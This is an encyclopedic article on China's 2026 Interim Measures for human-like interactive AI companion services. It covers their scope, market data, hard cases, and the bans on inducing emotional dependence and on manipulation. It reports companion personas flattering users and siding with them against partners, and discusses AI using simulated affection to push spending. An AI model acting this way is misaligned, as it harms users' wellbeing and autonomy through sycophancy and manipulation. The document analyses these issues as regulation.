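# China's Interim Measures on Human-like Interactive AI Services (2026)

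## AI companion services in China and the rules issued in April 2026

The Interim Measures on the Administration of Human-like Interactive AI Services (the Measures) are Chinese rules for AI services that imitate a person and keep up an emotional relationship with the user. Five government bodies issued them on 10 April 2026: the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC, the national internet regulator), the National Development and Reform Commission, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the Ministry of Public Security and the State Administration for Market Regulation. The Measures took effect on 15 July 2026. Legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026) describe them in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* as China's first dedicated rules on such services.

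The measures are Order No. 21 of the five bodies and have 32 articles in four chapters, according to *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a complete translation by the Japanese law firm シティユーワ法律事務所. Articles 1 to 5 define the regulated services and set out general principles. The deciding element of the definition is sustained emotional interaction with the public in mainland China, which excludes ordinary customer-service bots and study aids. Articles 6 to 25 contain nearly all the duties of providers, the organisations that offer the services. Articles 26 to 30 cover inspection and penalties, and the last chapter has two articles. Article 32 sets a starting date but no expiry date, despite the word "interim" in the title.

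In Chinese law, the Measures are a departmental rule, which is a rule that central government ministries and agencies issue. Departmental rules rank below the national legislature's statutes and the administrative regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet. Zhang Li, a law professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, classified the Measures this way in an interview for the Legal Daily (法治日报) report *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法》施行 “机械陪伴者”如何通过伦理安全关* (2026), and placed them below the Civil Code, the Personal Information Protection Law and the Data Security Law.

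China has no statute specifically on AI. The lawyers 贾 and 龙 (2026) pointed this out in *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评* when the draft appeared, and concluded that regulators had to rely on general laws instead. Article 1 of the final text names four of them: the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and the Regulations on the Protection of Minors in Cyberspace. The draft had named eight, starting with the Civil Code. The Measures rank below statutes and administrative regulations, so Article 30 requires authorities to first punish a violation under whichever of those covers it. The Measures' own fines, at most 200,000 yuan, apply only where no higher law has a penalty.

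The CAC coordinates supervision, and its local branches do so in each province. Article 4 also assigns some of the work to the departments for development and reform, industry, public security and market regulation, and to the press and publication authorities, which did not sign the order.

### Companion apps and personas

A companion app is built mainly for relationships with AI characters. Two Chinese examples are Xingye, from the AI company MiniMax, and Maoxiang, from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Each character, called a persona, has a fixed name, personality and voice, and is often created by a user rather than the company.

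Before AI companions existed, people in Chinese fan circles were already playing characters for one another in text chats, imitating a hero's tone and phrasing. In *七夕怪谈* (2026), an article on the business site Huxiu (虎嗅), a veteran of that scene said the trouble with human players was that they had lives of their own, so they chatted happily one day and vanished the next. An AI character replies even at three in the morning and stays gentle or sarcastic for as long as the user likes.

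Until July 2026 people could also make such characters inside general chatbots, above all ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen. Both apps called them "agents" (智能体), a word engineers use for something else. Huang Wenhong, a researcher at a state institute for the information industry, told the newspaper Science and Technology Daily that an agent in the engineers' sense breaks a task into steps, calls on tools and carries the task through (崔, 2026, *热点回应丨AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线*). A persona only has to stay in character and may do none of this.

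Making an AI companion takes no programming. The user writes a description of its name, temperament, past and way of talking, sometimes with standing instructions. The app stores this description and sends it with each new message to the language model, the program that writes the replies. The same model can therefore draft a work email for one person and answer another as a devoted boyfriend. Users can also choose a voice and hear the replies spoken in a call.

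Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, told 崔 that these systems can remember past conversations, the user's preferences and their own assigned role. This memory lets a user continue the same relationship from one conversation to the next. Sang attributed the July closure of the two chatbots' persona features to this combination of long-term memory and role settings, which can produce sustained emotional interaction and leave users feeling that they are talking to a real person.

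In *你的聊天“搭子”即将下线，AI情感陪伴产品断连倒计时*, 刘, 任 and 陈 (2026) of the Economic Observer, a business newspaper, interviewed a student about to begin her last year of secondary school. She had modelled a persona on a singer she liked and talked with it for more than 200 days. She had unlocked a function that let the persona phone her unprompted, and long use or payment unlocked others, such as company while falling asleep. She has a leg condition that classmates had mocked her for, so she gave the persona a standing instruction not to look down on her. When she brought up her leg, it offered to take her abroad and push her along to look at the sunset, and did not keep telling her to go to hospital.

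Users only partly control a persona's character, because it depends on the underlying model as well as the stored description, and the company can replace the model at any time. An executive at a large technology firm told 刘 and colleagues that some companies had switched to a more capable model and angered many users, who felt the character was no longer the same person.

Companies charge for the features that make a persona feel continuous. EVE, an app with three-dimensional characters released in 2026, advertises long-term companionship, memory, 3D calls and "affection levels" that unlock new parts of the story. Huxiu lists its monthly subscriptions at 68, 128 and 328 yuan. Maoxiang is cheaper. One user who moved there from Doubao ran out of "energy" after 15 to 20 minutes of chat and could then wait, watch an advertisement or subscribe for 25 yuan a month. Liu and colleagues found that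 in 2026 some companies withdrew conversational memory and the better models from users who did not pay. Many apps still allow free chat, but the fan-circle veteran in the Huxiu article said that the character no longer seems to love users as much when they stop at the paywall.

### Users and revenue

QuestMobile, a Chinese market research firm, publishes the most widely used counts of monthly users. For its 2026 figures, *豆包月活3.45亿一家独大！稳居AI应用榜首* (每日新闻摘录, 2026) covers March, *QuestMobile发布AI原生APP用户规模榜* (凤凰网科技, 2026) covers the first half of the year, and *QuestMobile发布Q3中国AI应用市场发展报告* (杨, 2026) covers the third quarter.

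| Monthly users, in millions | March 2026 | First half of 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 345 | 382 | 419 |
| Qwen | 166 | 167 | 158 |
| DeepSeek | 127 | 130 | 123 |
| Reported by | 每日新闻摘录 | 凤凰网科技 | 杨 |

These totals count everyone who opened the app, whether for homework, a recipe or a persona. They are an upper limit on the number of people who had an AI companion inside a general chatbot, and the true number was surely far lower. Doubao kept growing after it closed its persona feature, which suggests that most of its users used it for other things.

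User totals also depend on how they are counted. The data firm Xsignal put Doubao at 528 million users and Qwen at more than 200 million in June 2026, according to *AI App半年考*, a survey in the Beijing News (杜 and 罗, 2026). Xsignal's Doubao total includes website visitors as well as app users, which probably explains much of the gap with QuestMobile's 382 million.

The numbers for apps devoted to AI characters are smaller and harder to reconcile. Caixin Global's *China Proposes Rules on AI Companion Apps to Curb Addiction* (2025) cites QuestMobile's figure of 70.3 million active users of AI social apps in November 2025, which made them the third-largest category of AI application in the country. In a May 2026 ranking by the data platform AIGCRank, quoted by 刘 and colleagues, the two highest-ranked products of this type were Xingye, with an average of about 301,000 users a day, and Maoxiang,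 with about 257,000. Daily counts are lower than monthly ones because many people open an app once and forget it, but that alone doesn't explain why the first figure is more than a hundred times the two apps' combined total. Either many small apps make up the difference, or "AI social apps" is a much broader category than companion apps.

Head counts also don't measure how long people use these services. The average user of AI apps in China spent 173.5 minutes on them in September 2026, according to QuestMobile figures reported by 杨. An unnamed employee of Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business, told 刘 and colleagues that median use of companion products is about an hour a day, and that heavy users reach four or five hours. This is one person's account, based largely on customers who sell abroad. Even so, a few hundred thousand people who use an app for an hour a day are a different kind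 of audience from millions who open one occasionally.

Estimates of the market's size are hard to reconcile. An industry estimate puts the Chinese market for AI companionship at 50 billion yuan in 2025. 澎湃新闻's *AI陪伴市场一年暴增85%，孩子的情感正被算法接管* (2026), from the Shanghai news site The Paper, gives 38.7 billion yuan for 2024, up 85.3 percent from the year before. At that growth rate, the market would have reached about 72 billion yuan in 2025, so either growth fell to 29 percent within a year or the estimates count different things. The 2024 figures also imply a market of about 21 billion yuan in 2023. Chat apps alone could hardly have earned that much so early, since China's rules for public generative AI services only came into force in August of that year.

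Subscription prices allow a rough check of the estimate for 2025. Maoxiang costs 25 yuan a month, or 300 yuan a year. If all 70.3 million users of AI social apps had paid that, the total would have been about 21 billion yuan, less than half the estimate. Reaching 50 billion yuan at that price would take 167 million subscribers. At EVE's top rate of 328 yuan a month, it would take fewer than 13 million, but nothing suggests that so many people pay that much. A founder who shut down a companion company in 2025 told 刘 and colleagues that, excluding people who came for sexual content, at most about 30 percent of users returned the next day and few were keen to pay.

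The larger estimates presumably include other goods, such as talking toys and robots. Hardware does sell. 法治日报 reported that at the launch of a full-size humanoid robot in late June 2026, the company's head announced more than 13,000 orders before the event ended. But 50 billion yuan is almost certainly too high an estimate of what people in China spend on AI companions on their phones.

### Earlier Chinese rules on AI

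The Measures join a series of rules that began in 2022, each covering one use of AI. The provisions on recommendation algorithms, in force since 1 March 2022, cover the software that picks and ranks what people see in news feeds, video apps and search results. Companies must register certain algorithms with the CAC (algorithm filing) and let users switch off personal recommendations, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, an overview by 解, 任 and 周 (2026) for the law firm Han Kun. *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (国家网信办 [CAC], 2022) took effect on 10 January 2023 and covers deep synthesis, the artificial production of voices, faces, text and virtual people. *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (国家网信办, 2023) took effect on 15 August 2023 and covers any service that generates text, images, audio or video for the public. Rules on labelling AI-made content took effect on 1 September 2025, along with a national standard containing the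 technical details of the labels. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, think this timing matters because it let companies know from the first day how to comply. All these rules remain in force. *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) stresses to companies that a companion app must comply with all of them as well as the Measures.

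In the same weeks of spring 2026, ten government departments issued procedures for the ethical review of AI projects, and the CAC published draft rules on digital virtual humans, such as computer-generated presenters and likenesses of the dead. One product can fall under both CAC texts, the Measures and the draft on virtual humans. The lawyers 段, 王 and colleagues (2026) write in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* that the Measures concern how an algorithm behaves towards a user, while the draft concerns whose identity the algorithm appears under.

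### The regulator's reasons and the draft

The CAC explained the Measures in a news release and an official's answers to press questions. The official first said that human-like services had grown quickly and showed promise in cultural communication, childcare and companionship for older people. The official then listed four risks: harm to the physical and mental health of minors, threats to the security of online information, danger to people's lives and health, and a worsening of ethical problems. 程 (2026), in *告别“赛博恋人”？*, and Jiang (2026), in *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*, report these risks in nearly the same words.

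That list does not include emotional dependence as a separate item, although the Measures address it repeatedly. Article 8 bans inducing it, and Article 10 forbids providers from making it a goal of their service. The official press gave it more prominence by the time the rules took effect. *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (郭, 2026), published in the state-run Economic Information Daily on 15 July, singled out users' emotional dependence as a deeper risk that had gradually come to light.

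The benefits in the official's answer reflect Chinese policy, which has promoted emotional AI for years. 董 and 汪 trace this support from the 2017 national AI plan, which called for assistants capable of emotional interaction, to the State Council's 2025 "AI Plus" policy, which urged faster development of companion-type apps. The Measures continue it and steer the industry towards uses the state approves of. Article 6 encourages providers to extend their services to childcare, company for the elderly and support for people with special needs.

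In September 2025, a Chinese standards body issued a formal warning in its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a catalogue of AI risks. According to Singer and Sheehan, the risks listed included "addiction and dependence on anthropomorphic interaction AI products" and the power of such products to influence what users do. They trace the concern to two sources, one domestic and one American. China already limits the hours minors may spend on video games and requires mobile internet providers to offer a restricted mode for children, so it had tools against addiction that it could apply to AI. A Florida mother's lawsuit against the companion company Character.AI after her son's suicide also came up repeatedly in Chinese policy discussions. According to the two researchers, China had seen no comparably notorious case at the time, which, if right, means the rules were in good part a precaution.

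The CAC published its draft on 27 December 2025. 国家网信办's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025) invited comments by email or post until 25 January 2026. The CAC had written the draft alone, but it issued the final text jointly with four other bodies, 75 days after the comment deadline. Companies then had just over three months to prepare.

The final Measures differ considerably from the draft, and some accounts confuse the two. The day before the rules took effect, the Economic Observer published a list of duties that included having a human take over the conversation whenever a user showed signs of self-harm, which was a provision of the draft. Article 13 of the final text requires the provider to step in with help and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact, but it does not require a human to take over.

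## Which services the rules cover

Article 2 sets out which services the Measures cover, and regulators rewrote it heavily after the comment period. The Measures apply to anyone who uses AI to offer the public in mainland China a service that imitates a person's personality traits, ways of thinking and style of communication, and that provides sustained emotional interaction. They do not cover a service that lacks even one of these elements, although the older rules on generative AI, algorithms and labelling may still apply to it.

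### The elements of the definition

The Measures do not define AI technology, and the term excludes few services because nearly every chat app now runs on a language model. It does exclude the human role-players in fan circles, and probably also game characters that only play back scripted lines.

The service must also be open to the public. Lawyers at Latham & Watkins think that services for internal use or for research and development would likely fall outside the Measures, so a company could test an AI companion on its own staff first. An app with fifty users can still fall under Article 2, because the thresholds in Article 22 (one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users) determine only when a safety assessment is required. The public must be in mainland China, so the Measures don't cover a companion that a Chinese company offers only to users abroad.

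The draft referred to imitating "human" traits, while the final text refers to those of a "natural person", the legal term for an individual as opposed to a company. The person need not exist, so an invented boyfriend qualifies, as does a copy of a famous singer. The definition does not include appearance, so a text-only service can meet it. 段, 王 and colleagues argue that text or voice alone often engages a user's feelings more easily than a visible body does, because a body leaves less to the imagination. A robot pet that purrs but never talks is harder to fit under the definition because it imitates an animal.

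The Chinese text joins personality, thinking and communication style with "and", so a company could argue that the rules don't cover a chatbot that copies a person's tone but not a person's thinking. That argument looks weak for a language model, because it shows some version of all three whenever it converses fluently.

Most disputes will be about the remaining element, sustained emotional interaction. Article 2 gives care, companionship and support as examples of emotional interaction, whether through text, images, audio, video or other forms. It doesn't specify how many days, sessions or messages make an interaction "sustained". 段, 王 and colleagues call this word the key to the distinction. Much chatbot use falls between their two examples, long-term emotional companionship, which is covered, and a single chat with a customer-service bot, which is not.

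The last paragraph of Article 2 excludes intelligent customer service, knowledge questions and answers, work assistants, learning and education, scientific research and similar services, but only if they involve no sustained emotional interaction. Services without such interaction already fall outside the definition, so the paragraph mainly reassures makers of ordinary tools by listing their types of product. A homework helper that also acts as a loyal friend is covered like any companion app, even if it is labeled an educational tool.

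Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reported that the rules exclude "task-oriented AI applications" such as customer service and education, but omitted the condition attached to this exclusion. The same article listed customer service among the areas in which people use AI companions. The overseas edition of the People's Daily included the condition in *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界* (2026).

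### What changed from the draft

The CAC's draft of December 2025 had a much shorter definition. The table compares it with the final text, as translated by シティユーワ法律事務所.

| | Draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Traits the service imitates | Those of humans | Those of a natural person |
| What the service offers | Emotional interaction | Sustained emotional interaction |
| Examples of that interaction | None | Emotional care, companionship, support |
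| Exclusions | None | Customer service, knowledge questions, work assistants, education, research and the like, if without sustained emotional interaction |
| Form | Products or services | Services |
| Definition of "provider" | Organisations and individuals that use AI to provide such services | None |

Singer and Sheehan explained in February 2026 why the draft could have covered nearly every public chatbot. Almost all of them communicate in ways that resemble a human personality, and most will respond emotionally if a user prompts them to. The draft's definition required only these two things, so a chatbot used almost entirely for spreadsheets would have met it by comforting one user after a failed exam.

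The draft's structure also indicated that its general category covered more than companions. Within that category was a narrower one, "emotional companionship services", which the draft did not define. These services had extra duties, such as getting a guardian's consent for minors and providing an easy way out of the conversation. 贾 and 龙 were unsure whether the draft excluded even a chatbot that only discussed knowledge and popular science.

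Such a wide scope would have burdened AI companies. The draft required providers to get each user's separate consent before training a model on that user's conversations, and Singer and Sheehan reported that almost all Chinese AI companies relied on such data. They doubted that the CAC wanted to impose this requirement on every chatbot in the country, since the trend for three years had been to make compliance easier so as not to hold back Chinese AI. They suggested that one option was to regulate a type of behaviour that many products can display, rather than a product category.

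The final text dropped the draft's separate category for emotional companionship and narrowed the general one. The Measures now cover roughly the services that the draft had placed in the emotional companionship category.

### Where emotional interaction begins

Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who helps draft standards at TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, had meanwhile proposed a technical test. As Singer and Sheehan summarise it, a dialogue would count as an emotional interaction if it met two of three criteria: the AI system has emotion recognition switched on, the results of that recognition affect its output, and the system shows a "structured empathetic style".

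In effect, a dialogue qualifies only if the system recognizes the user's mood and either adjusts its replies accordingly or has an empathetic style. A system cannot meet the condition on output without also meeting the condition on recognition, because recognition must be running to affect the output.

A bank's telephone bot that detects anger in a caller's voice and softens its tone would pass Hong's test within a minute, though few people would call it a companion. A boyfriend persona described as tender in every reply, whatever the user's mood, could fail the test and not count as emotional interaction if the app has no function for reading emotions.

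Language models make this worse, because they often have no separate part for recognising feelings. The same process detects the misery in "I had an awful day" and produces the answer. If that counts as recognition, nearly every chatbot qualifies. If only a dedicated function counts, many companion apps fall outside the rules, and others could avoid them by removing that function.

Hong's test also fits poorly with the duties the Measures impose. It classifies individual dialogues, and one app may hold some that qualify and some that do not. But a provider must file a safety assessment when it launches the service and collect a user's age and an emergency contact at registration, before there is any dialogue to classify.

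Hong was working on the draft, which had no requirement of duration. Zhang Linghan, who heads the institute for AI law at China University of Political Science and Law, commented on the final text and emphasized the word "sustained". In *拟人化互动服务之变* (林, 彭 and 冯, 2026), a report in the Southern Metropolis Daily, Zhang said that this word distinguishes emotional companions from productivity tools, and that the rules never covered personas for looking things up or writing documents. Zhang warned that a tool would break the rules if it acquired an "emotional memory" and drifted into companionship. Zhang thought Doubao and Qwen closed the whole feature because platforms could not check every user-made persona for this.

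Zhang's emphasis on "sustained" excludes the bank's telephone bot, since one call is not sustained. It covers the tender persona without emotion recognition, provided the user comes back. It is less help with a fitness coach in an app that greets the user by name every morning for a year and praises each run. The coach's encouragement is sustained, but the emphasis on duration doesn't settle whether it counts as emotional support.

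Someone in despair may confide in a companion app on the first night of using it. The Measures apply from the first message if "sustained" describes what the app offers, but do not yet apply if it describes what this user has done so far. The first reading fits the text better, because Article 2 concerns the service that a company provides, and the duty to ask for an emergency contact at registration would make little sense otherwise.

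董 and 汪 are not satisfied with either word. They call emotional interaction a highly abstract notion and want a clear line between it, which builds a bond, and functional interaction, which gives information or completes a task. They warn that without this line, low-risk services will face strict supervision and regulators will spread their attention too thinly. Part of this objection applies more to the draft than to the final text, which already excludes customer service and education. But they are right that the line is unclear, because the final text still does not explain how to recognise emotional interaction.

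They suggest four signs:

- the system holds many connected exchanges with the same user;
- it adapts its replies to that user's history or preferences;
- its responses go beyond a task into comfort, company or care of the relationship;
- its main purpose is to create something like a human relationship.

A service does not have to show all four. 董 and 汪 do not give a minimum number, so the four help in judging a service but are not a test like Hong's.

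They propose rewriting Article 2 as a general clause with two lists. The general clause would cover products and services that interact emotionally with a specific user in a sustained way, and for which building, maintaining or strengthening a lasting emotional relationship is a main function or feature. The first list would give typical cases, including AI pets, virtual companions, virtual idols, non-medical emotional counselling, and imitations of relatives, teachers or colleagues. The second would exclude game characters that keep to the game, aids for tasks such as government enquiries or explaining lessons, and research or testing systems that are closed to the public.

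Lists like these would save many companies legal fees, but they would also create a loophole that the present text closes. Their exclusion for task aids has no condition about sustained emotional interaction, so the maker of a tutoring app that flirts with users could argue that its educational purpose exempts it.

### Hard cases

Each service below is assumed to run on AI and to be open to the public in mainland China. Whether the rules cover it then depends on whether it imitates a human and provides sustained emotional interaction.

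**A romance persona** is a clear case of a covered service. The persona that the secondary-school student modelled on a singer shows all four of the signs that 董 and 汪 list. Sang Jitao told 崔 that a stricter framework now applies to companion and role-playing personas but not to task personas. Hong's test is the only one that might exclude the student's persona, if the app had no emotion recognition.

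**A speaking-practice tutor** starts out under the exclusion for education. Its pleasant voice and patient manner imitate a person, but a user falling in love with it does not by itself turn the lessons into an emotional service. That depends on how the tutor responds. If it answers a declaration of love by correcting the grammar and returning to the exercise, the company is still providing language practice. The exclusion no longer applies if the tutor remembers the declaration, calls the user "darling" the next day and asks why there was no lesson on Sunday.

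The companion app MoMood shows how loosely companies can use such labels. When the Southern Metropolis Daily tested it on 14 July 2026, users under 18 had to enter a guardian's details and could then choose only English practice or emotional relief. 林 and colleagues reported that the app presented both as "knowledge and popular science" interactions. English practice may well fit under education, but emotional relief is very close to the emotional support that Article 2 lists as an example, whatever its label. Article 14 bans only virtual intimate relationships for minors, so MoMood could still offer them emotional relief, but it would have to give them the other protections in the Measures.

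**A general chatbot that someone uses as a confidant** is much harder to classify. China Daily's *Boundaries set for AI companionship* (2026) opens with Zhao Jie, 27, who got angry when someone bumped into her on the subway but did not call a friend or message her boyfriend. Suppose someone in that mood opens a general chatbot instead, and does so every night. The user has not created a persona, and the company advertises the chatbot as a tool for answering questions. Yet it replies like a patient friend and, if it has a memory, asks the next evening whether things have got better at work.

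That is sustained emotional support. Article 2 does not require such support to be the product's main function; 董 and 汪 would require it to be a main function or at least a main "feature". Read literally, the Measures therefore cover the chatbot, including when people ask it for recipes, which makes their scope nearly the same as the draft's. Regulators can avoid this by looking at what the company designed and promoted, and by treating the nightly confidences as one user's way of using a general tool. The exclusion for knowledge questions suggests that they meant to do so. A company weakens the argument that its chatbot is a general tool if it adds long-term memory and an affectionate tone.

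Daily use alone does not bring a smart speaker under the Measures. *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (Beijing Review, 2026) describes Chen Xiulan, a 78-year-old retired teacher in Changchun who has spoken to her speaker every day for two years. Her use is sustained, and the speaker's warm synthetic voice imitates a person to some degree. But she asks it only about the weather and what to wear, and thanks it for the answers, so on these facts the speaker is outside the Measures. California's law on companion chatbots expressly excludes voice assistants that do not maintain a relationship. The Measures have no such exclusion, so a speaker that began to ask Chen about her late friends and offer to keep her company in the evenings would come under Article 2.

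**A persona of a dead relative** imitates a natural person more exactly than any other service here. If a widow talks with it week after week, it provides companionship and the Measures apply. The draft Measures would have banned providers from imitating older users' relatives, but the final text bans virtual relatives only for minors. A single birthday greeting in a dead father's voice falls outside the Measures because it involves no sustained interaction. It could still come under the CAC's draft rules on digital virtual humans, which contain provisions on the personal interests of the dead, as 段, 王 and colleagues note.

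**Game characters** have no separate exclusion either. A character that uses a language model to hand out quests and haggle over swords has task-based exchanges with the player, much like customer service. But a game whose point is to win a character's love, with memory, calls and rising levels of affection, offers what Article 2 describes. The exclusion that 董 and 汪 propose, modelled on California's, would exempt game characters that keep to plot, gameplay and scenes and avoid topics such as self-harm. This works well for the character who sells swords, but in a romance game the relationship is the plot, so a company could use the exclusion to keep what is effectively a companion app outside the rules.

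The robot maker UBTech launched its U1 series of **humanoid robots** in Shenzhen on 30 June 2026, at prices from 119,800 to 990,000 yuan. UBTech told 林 and colleagues that the robots are for adults and offer companionship but not intimacy: "not a boyfriend, girlfriend or partner". The lack of intimacy does not take them out of scope, because Article 2 requires only companionship, and UBTech itself treats the Measures as its minimum standard. Coverage is clearer for a robot whose conversation depends on a model that the company keeps running than for one that works entirely offline after the sale, because the final text covers "services", while the draft covered "products or services". The law professor Zhang Li did not make this distinction when she applied the Measures to companion robots in comments to 法治日报, and added that the robots still need more detailed standards and rules on liability.

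### Services from abroad

Lawyers have reached different views on whether the rules cover companies outside China, though they were reading different versions. 贾 and 龙 observed that the draft did not limit providers to Chinese companies, and that its wording on providing a service to the public in China could include services from abroad. Latham & Watkins pointed out that the 2023 rules on generative AI expressly apply to foreign providers, while the final Measures do not mention them, and concluded that offshore providers are unlikely to be covered.

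Article 2 still contains the phrase that 贾 and 龙 relied on. It specifies where the users are, not where the company is, so read literally it can still cover an American app with users in Shanghai. The procedures in the Measures, however, support Latham & Watkins's reading. A provider must submit its safety assessment to the internet regulator of the province where it is located, and a company in California is not in any Chinese province. The summons for talks that Article 29 allows would also be hard to enforce against its managers.

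In practice, app store checks may matter more than which reading is correct. Article 25 requires app stores to check the safety assessments and filings of apps that offer human-like interaction, and to refuse or remove apps that break the rules. A foreign company may therefore have to produce these documents to list a companion app in a Chinese store, even if a court would never have required them. If a foreign company sets up a Chinese subsidiary to run the service, the rules cover the subsidiary as an ordinary domestic provider.

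### App operators, model suppliers and persona makers

Even when Article 2 clearly covers a service, it may be unclear who provides it. One company may train the base model, another adapt it, a third run the app and a fourth build the robot or toy that speaks. In the legal commentary *拟人化互动服务的技术标准与法律法规如何衔接* (马, 2026), Ma Yufei lists these four roles and asks which of them technical standards should address. Ma argues that regulation should address a continuing relationship, which cannot be assessed by reviewing single replies. That makes responsibility harder to divide, because the relationship depends on the model's behavior, the app's memory and the persona's description together.

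The final text does not define the provider, whereas the draft defined it to include individuals as well as organisations. Most of the duties in the final text still imply that the provider is the company that runs the app, since only that company can make an agreement with the user, switch an account to minor mode, contact a guardian or stop a conversation when the user wants to leave.

This also resolves most questions about users who write personas and publish them for others. Under the draft's definition, such a user might have counted as a provider and had to file reports with the provincial regulator. Under the final text, the platform is responsible instead. Tian Feng, who heads an AI research institute, told 林 and colleagues that platforms the size of Doubao and Qwen easily exceed the user thresholds for a safety assessment, and that they would have unlimited responsibility for reviewing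 their many user-made personas. The draft rules on virtual humans divide responsibility differently. According to 段, 王 and colleagues, they distinguish between technical supporters, providers, users and the platforms that spread the content, and they make users share the provider's duties to disclose identity, review content and respond to emergencies.

The rules' coverage is least clear for companies that supply models. Article 11 sets requirements for pre-training and fine-tuning data, which seems to be a model maker's work, but it binds only providers. A small companion company that rents a model through an interface does no pre-training, and the supplier that trained the model may never have offered a companion service to the public. The duty can then apply to neither company, although the supplier may still have to meet the training-data requirements in the rules on generative AI.

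董 and 汪 would settle this with a new article that distinguishes direct from indirect providers. Direct providers use a model to offer the service to users and would carry the duties of protection, monitoring and emergency response, since they design the product and earn money from the time people spend on it. Indirect providers supply the model, interface, data processing or other essential technology, and their liability would grow with what they know:

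- A supplier of a general model that has no reason to expect its use in a companion would have only general duties, such as lawful training data and basic security.
- One that knows or ought to know of such use, and goes on supplying the model without reasonable limits, would have a duty of care and be liable for its own fault.
- One that knows the use is illegal or plainly dangerous to users could be liable for supporting it.

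They would also have suppliers forbid emotional manipulation in their contracts, watch for obviously risky use of the interface, prevent abuse through measures such as request limits, and restrict or cut off customers whose apps prove dangerous.

The scheme is sensible, but much would depend on how the words "ought to know" are interpreted. A supplier sees requests arriving from a customer's software and may not know who is using it. But the persona's description usually accompanies each message, so the words "you are her devoted husband" pass through the supplier's machines thousands of times a day. Some suppliers also follow their customers' business closely. For example, the employee of ByteDance's cloud arm could estimate daily use of companion products. Such a supplier would find it hard to plead ignorance under the rule that 董 and 汪 propose, though it does not yet need that defence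 under the current Measures.

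## Emotional dependence and emotional manipulation

The Measures restrict how services that meet the definition in Article 2 may influence users' emotions. Article 8(5) bans pleasing users or agreeing with them excessively, in ways that induce emotional dependence or addiction and harm their real relationships. Article 8(6) bans manipulating users' emotions to bring about unreasonable decisions that damage their lawful rights and interests. Both bans protect adults as well as minors.

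The Measures allow a persona to express ordinary warmth. According to 段, 王 and colleagues, the rules target the improper manipulation of users through simulated feelings, not emotional expression or a human-like image as such. A persona may say that it enjoyed the conversation. It may even use affection to persuade a user to make a reasonable decision that serves the user, such as to stop putting off the dentist.

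The same lawyers distinguish the two bans by what each protects. They read the ban on inducing dependence as a response to the worry that an endlessly patient, always positive companion will change what people expect of one another and weaken their social skills. They say the ban on manipulating decisions protects people's freedom to decide for themselves, and their examples are improper sales pressure and investment advice.

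One Maoxiang user's experience illustrates the difference between the bans on emotional dependence in Article 8(5) and emotional manipulation in Article 8(6). For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed a 20-year-old woman who had been with her companion on the app for more than a year. When she told it about a problem with her boyfriend, it would say that she was right and he was wrong, and she turned to it more often because she could count on its agreement. If she left her boyfriend because of these conversations, Article 8(5) would be the relevant ban. Article 8(6) would hardly apply, since leaving a boyfriend may be unwise but does not damage her legal rights. It would apply if the companion played on her sympathy until she spent her rent money on the app.

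In the interview with 法治日报, Zhang Li gave the example of a company that manipulates users by exploiting their illness or age to get them to spend unreasonably or transfer property. Article 8(6) is broader and also protects a healthy 30-year-old. But the Measures don't specify when spending becomes unreasonable. Taking out a loan to buy virtual gifts would probably count, though a subscription at 25 yuan a month surely wouldn't.

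### Whether Article 8(5) requires both inducement and harm

Readers of Article 8(5) disagree about what a regulator must prove. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* reads it as banning catering to users that induces dependence "or" damages real relationships. The Japanese translation by シティユーワ法律事務所 joins the two effects, so a violation requires both.

The Chinese wording, which 郭 reproduces, favours the translators' reading. Its only "or" (或者) is between dependence and addiction. The damage to relationships is joined on with just a comma, a common way to add a result in Chinese. Article 8(6) has the same structure, with a comma between inducing unreasonable decisions and damaging users' rights. If the two bans are read consistently, each requires damage.

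Whether Article 8(5) requires harm to real relationships matters most for people who have few of them. Suppose a widower with no close friends talks to a persona every night and can no longer do without it. If the article requires such harm, the company can answer that he had no relationships to harm. On Just Security's reading, inducing his dependence would be enough for a violation.

The two elements also call for different evidence. To establish inducement, a regulator would look at the company's conduct, including the replies its characters give and the messages they send. Harm to the user may show up in chat records of someone repeatedly cancelling dinners, and relatives may confirm it, but neither proves that the app was the cause. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of AI companionship, emotional dependence occurred together with what the study calls relational harm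 25 times. One participant, whose loneliness may well have come before the dependence, told the AI that venting to it was sad "because it feels like I have no one else".

### Article 10 and a company's goals

The duties in Article 10 apply whether or not anyone has shown harm. Its first paragraph makes providers responsible for safety from a service's launch to its closure, and requires them to put safety measures into operation at the same time as the functions they protect. The second paragraph requires every provider to be able to protect privacy and personal information, warn of overreliance, guide users on emotional boundaries and protect mental health. "Emotional boundaries" is undefined, but a persona that tells a user to keep Saturday free for a friend would presumably count as guidance.

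The same paragraph bans providers from aiming to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction and dependence. This would help the widower, because a company that set out to make him dependent would violate Article 10 whether or not he had friends. But the aim is hard to prove, because few companies would put it in writing, and nearly all companies want users to come back, so that alone isn't evidence of it.

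Wanting users to come back can't be illegal in itself, because then no app could comply. Chen Liang, dean of the AI law school at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, told 郭 that the Measures push companies away from pursuing total immersion and high user "stickiness" and towards interaction with limits. That description doesn't establish where the legal limit falls. Advertising may sometimes reveal a company's goals. Zhang Li warned makers of companion robots against promising to "replace family affection" or "cure loneliness", since they cannot prove such claims and may mislead buyers. The first slogan would also count against a company as evidence of a goal that Article 10 bans.

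### Designs that keep users talking

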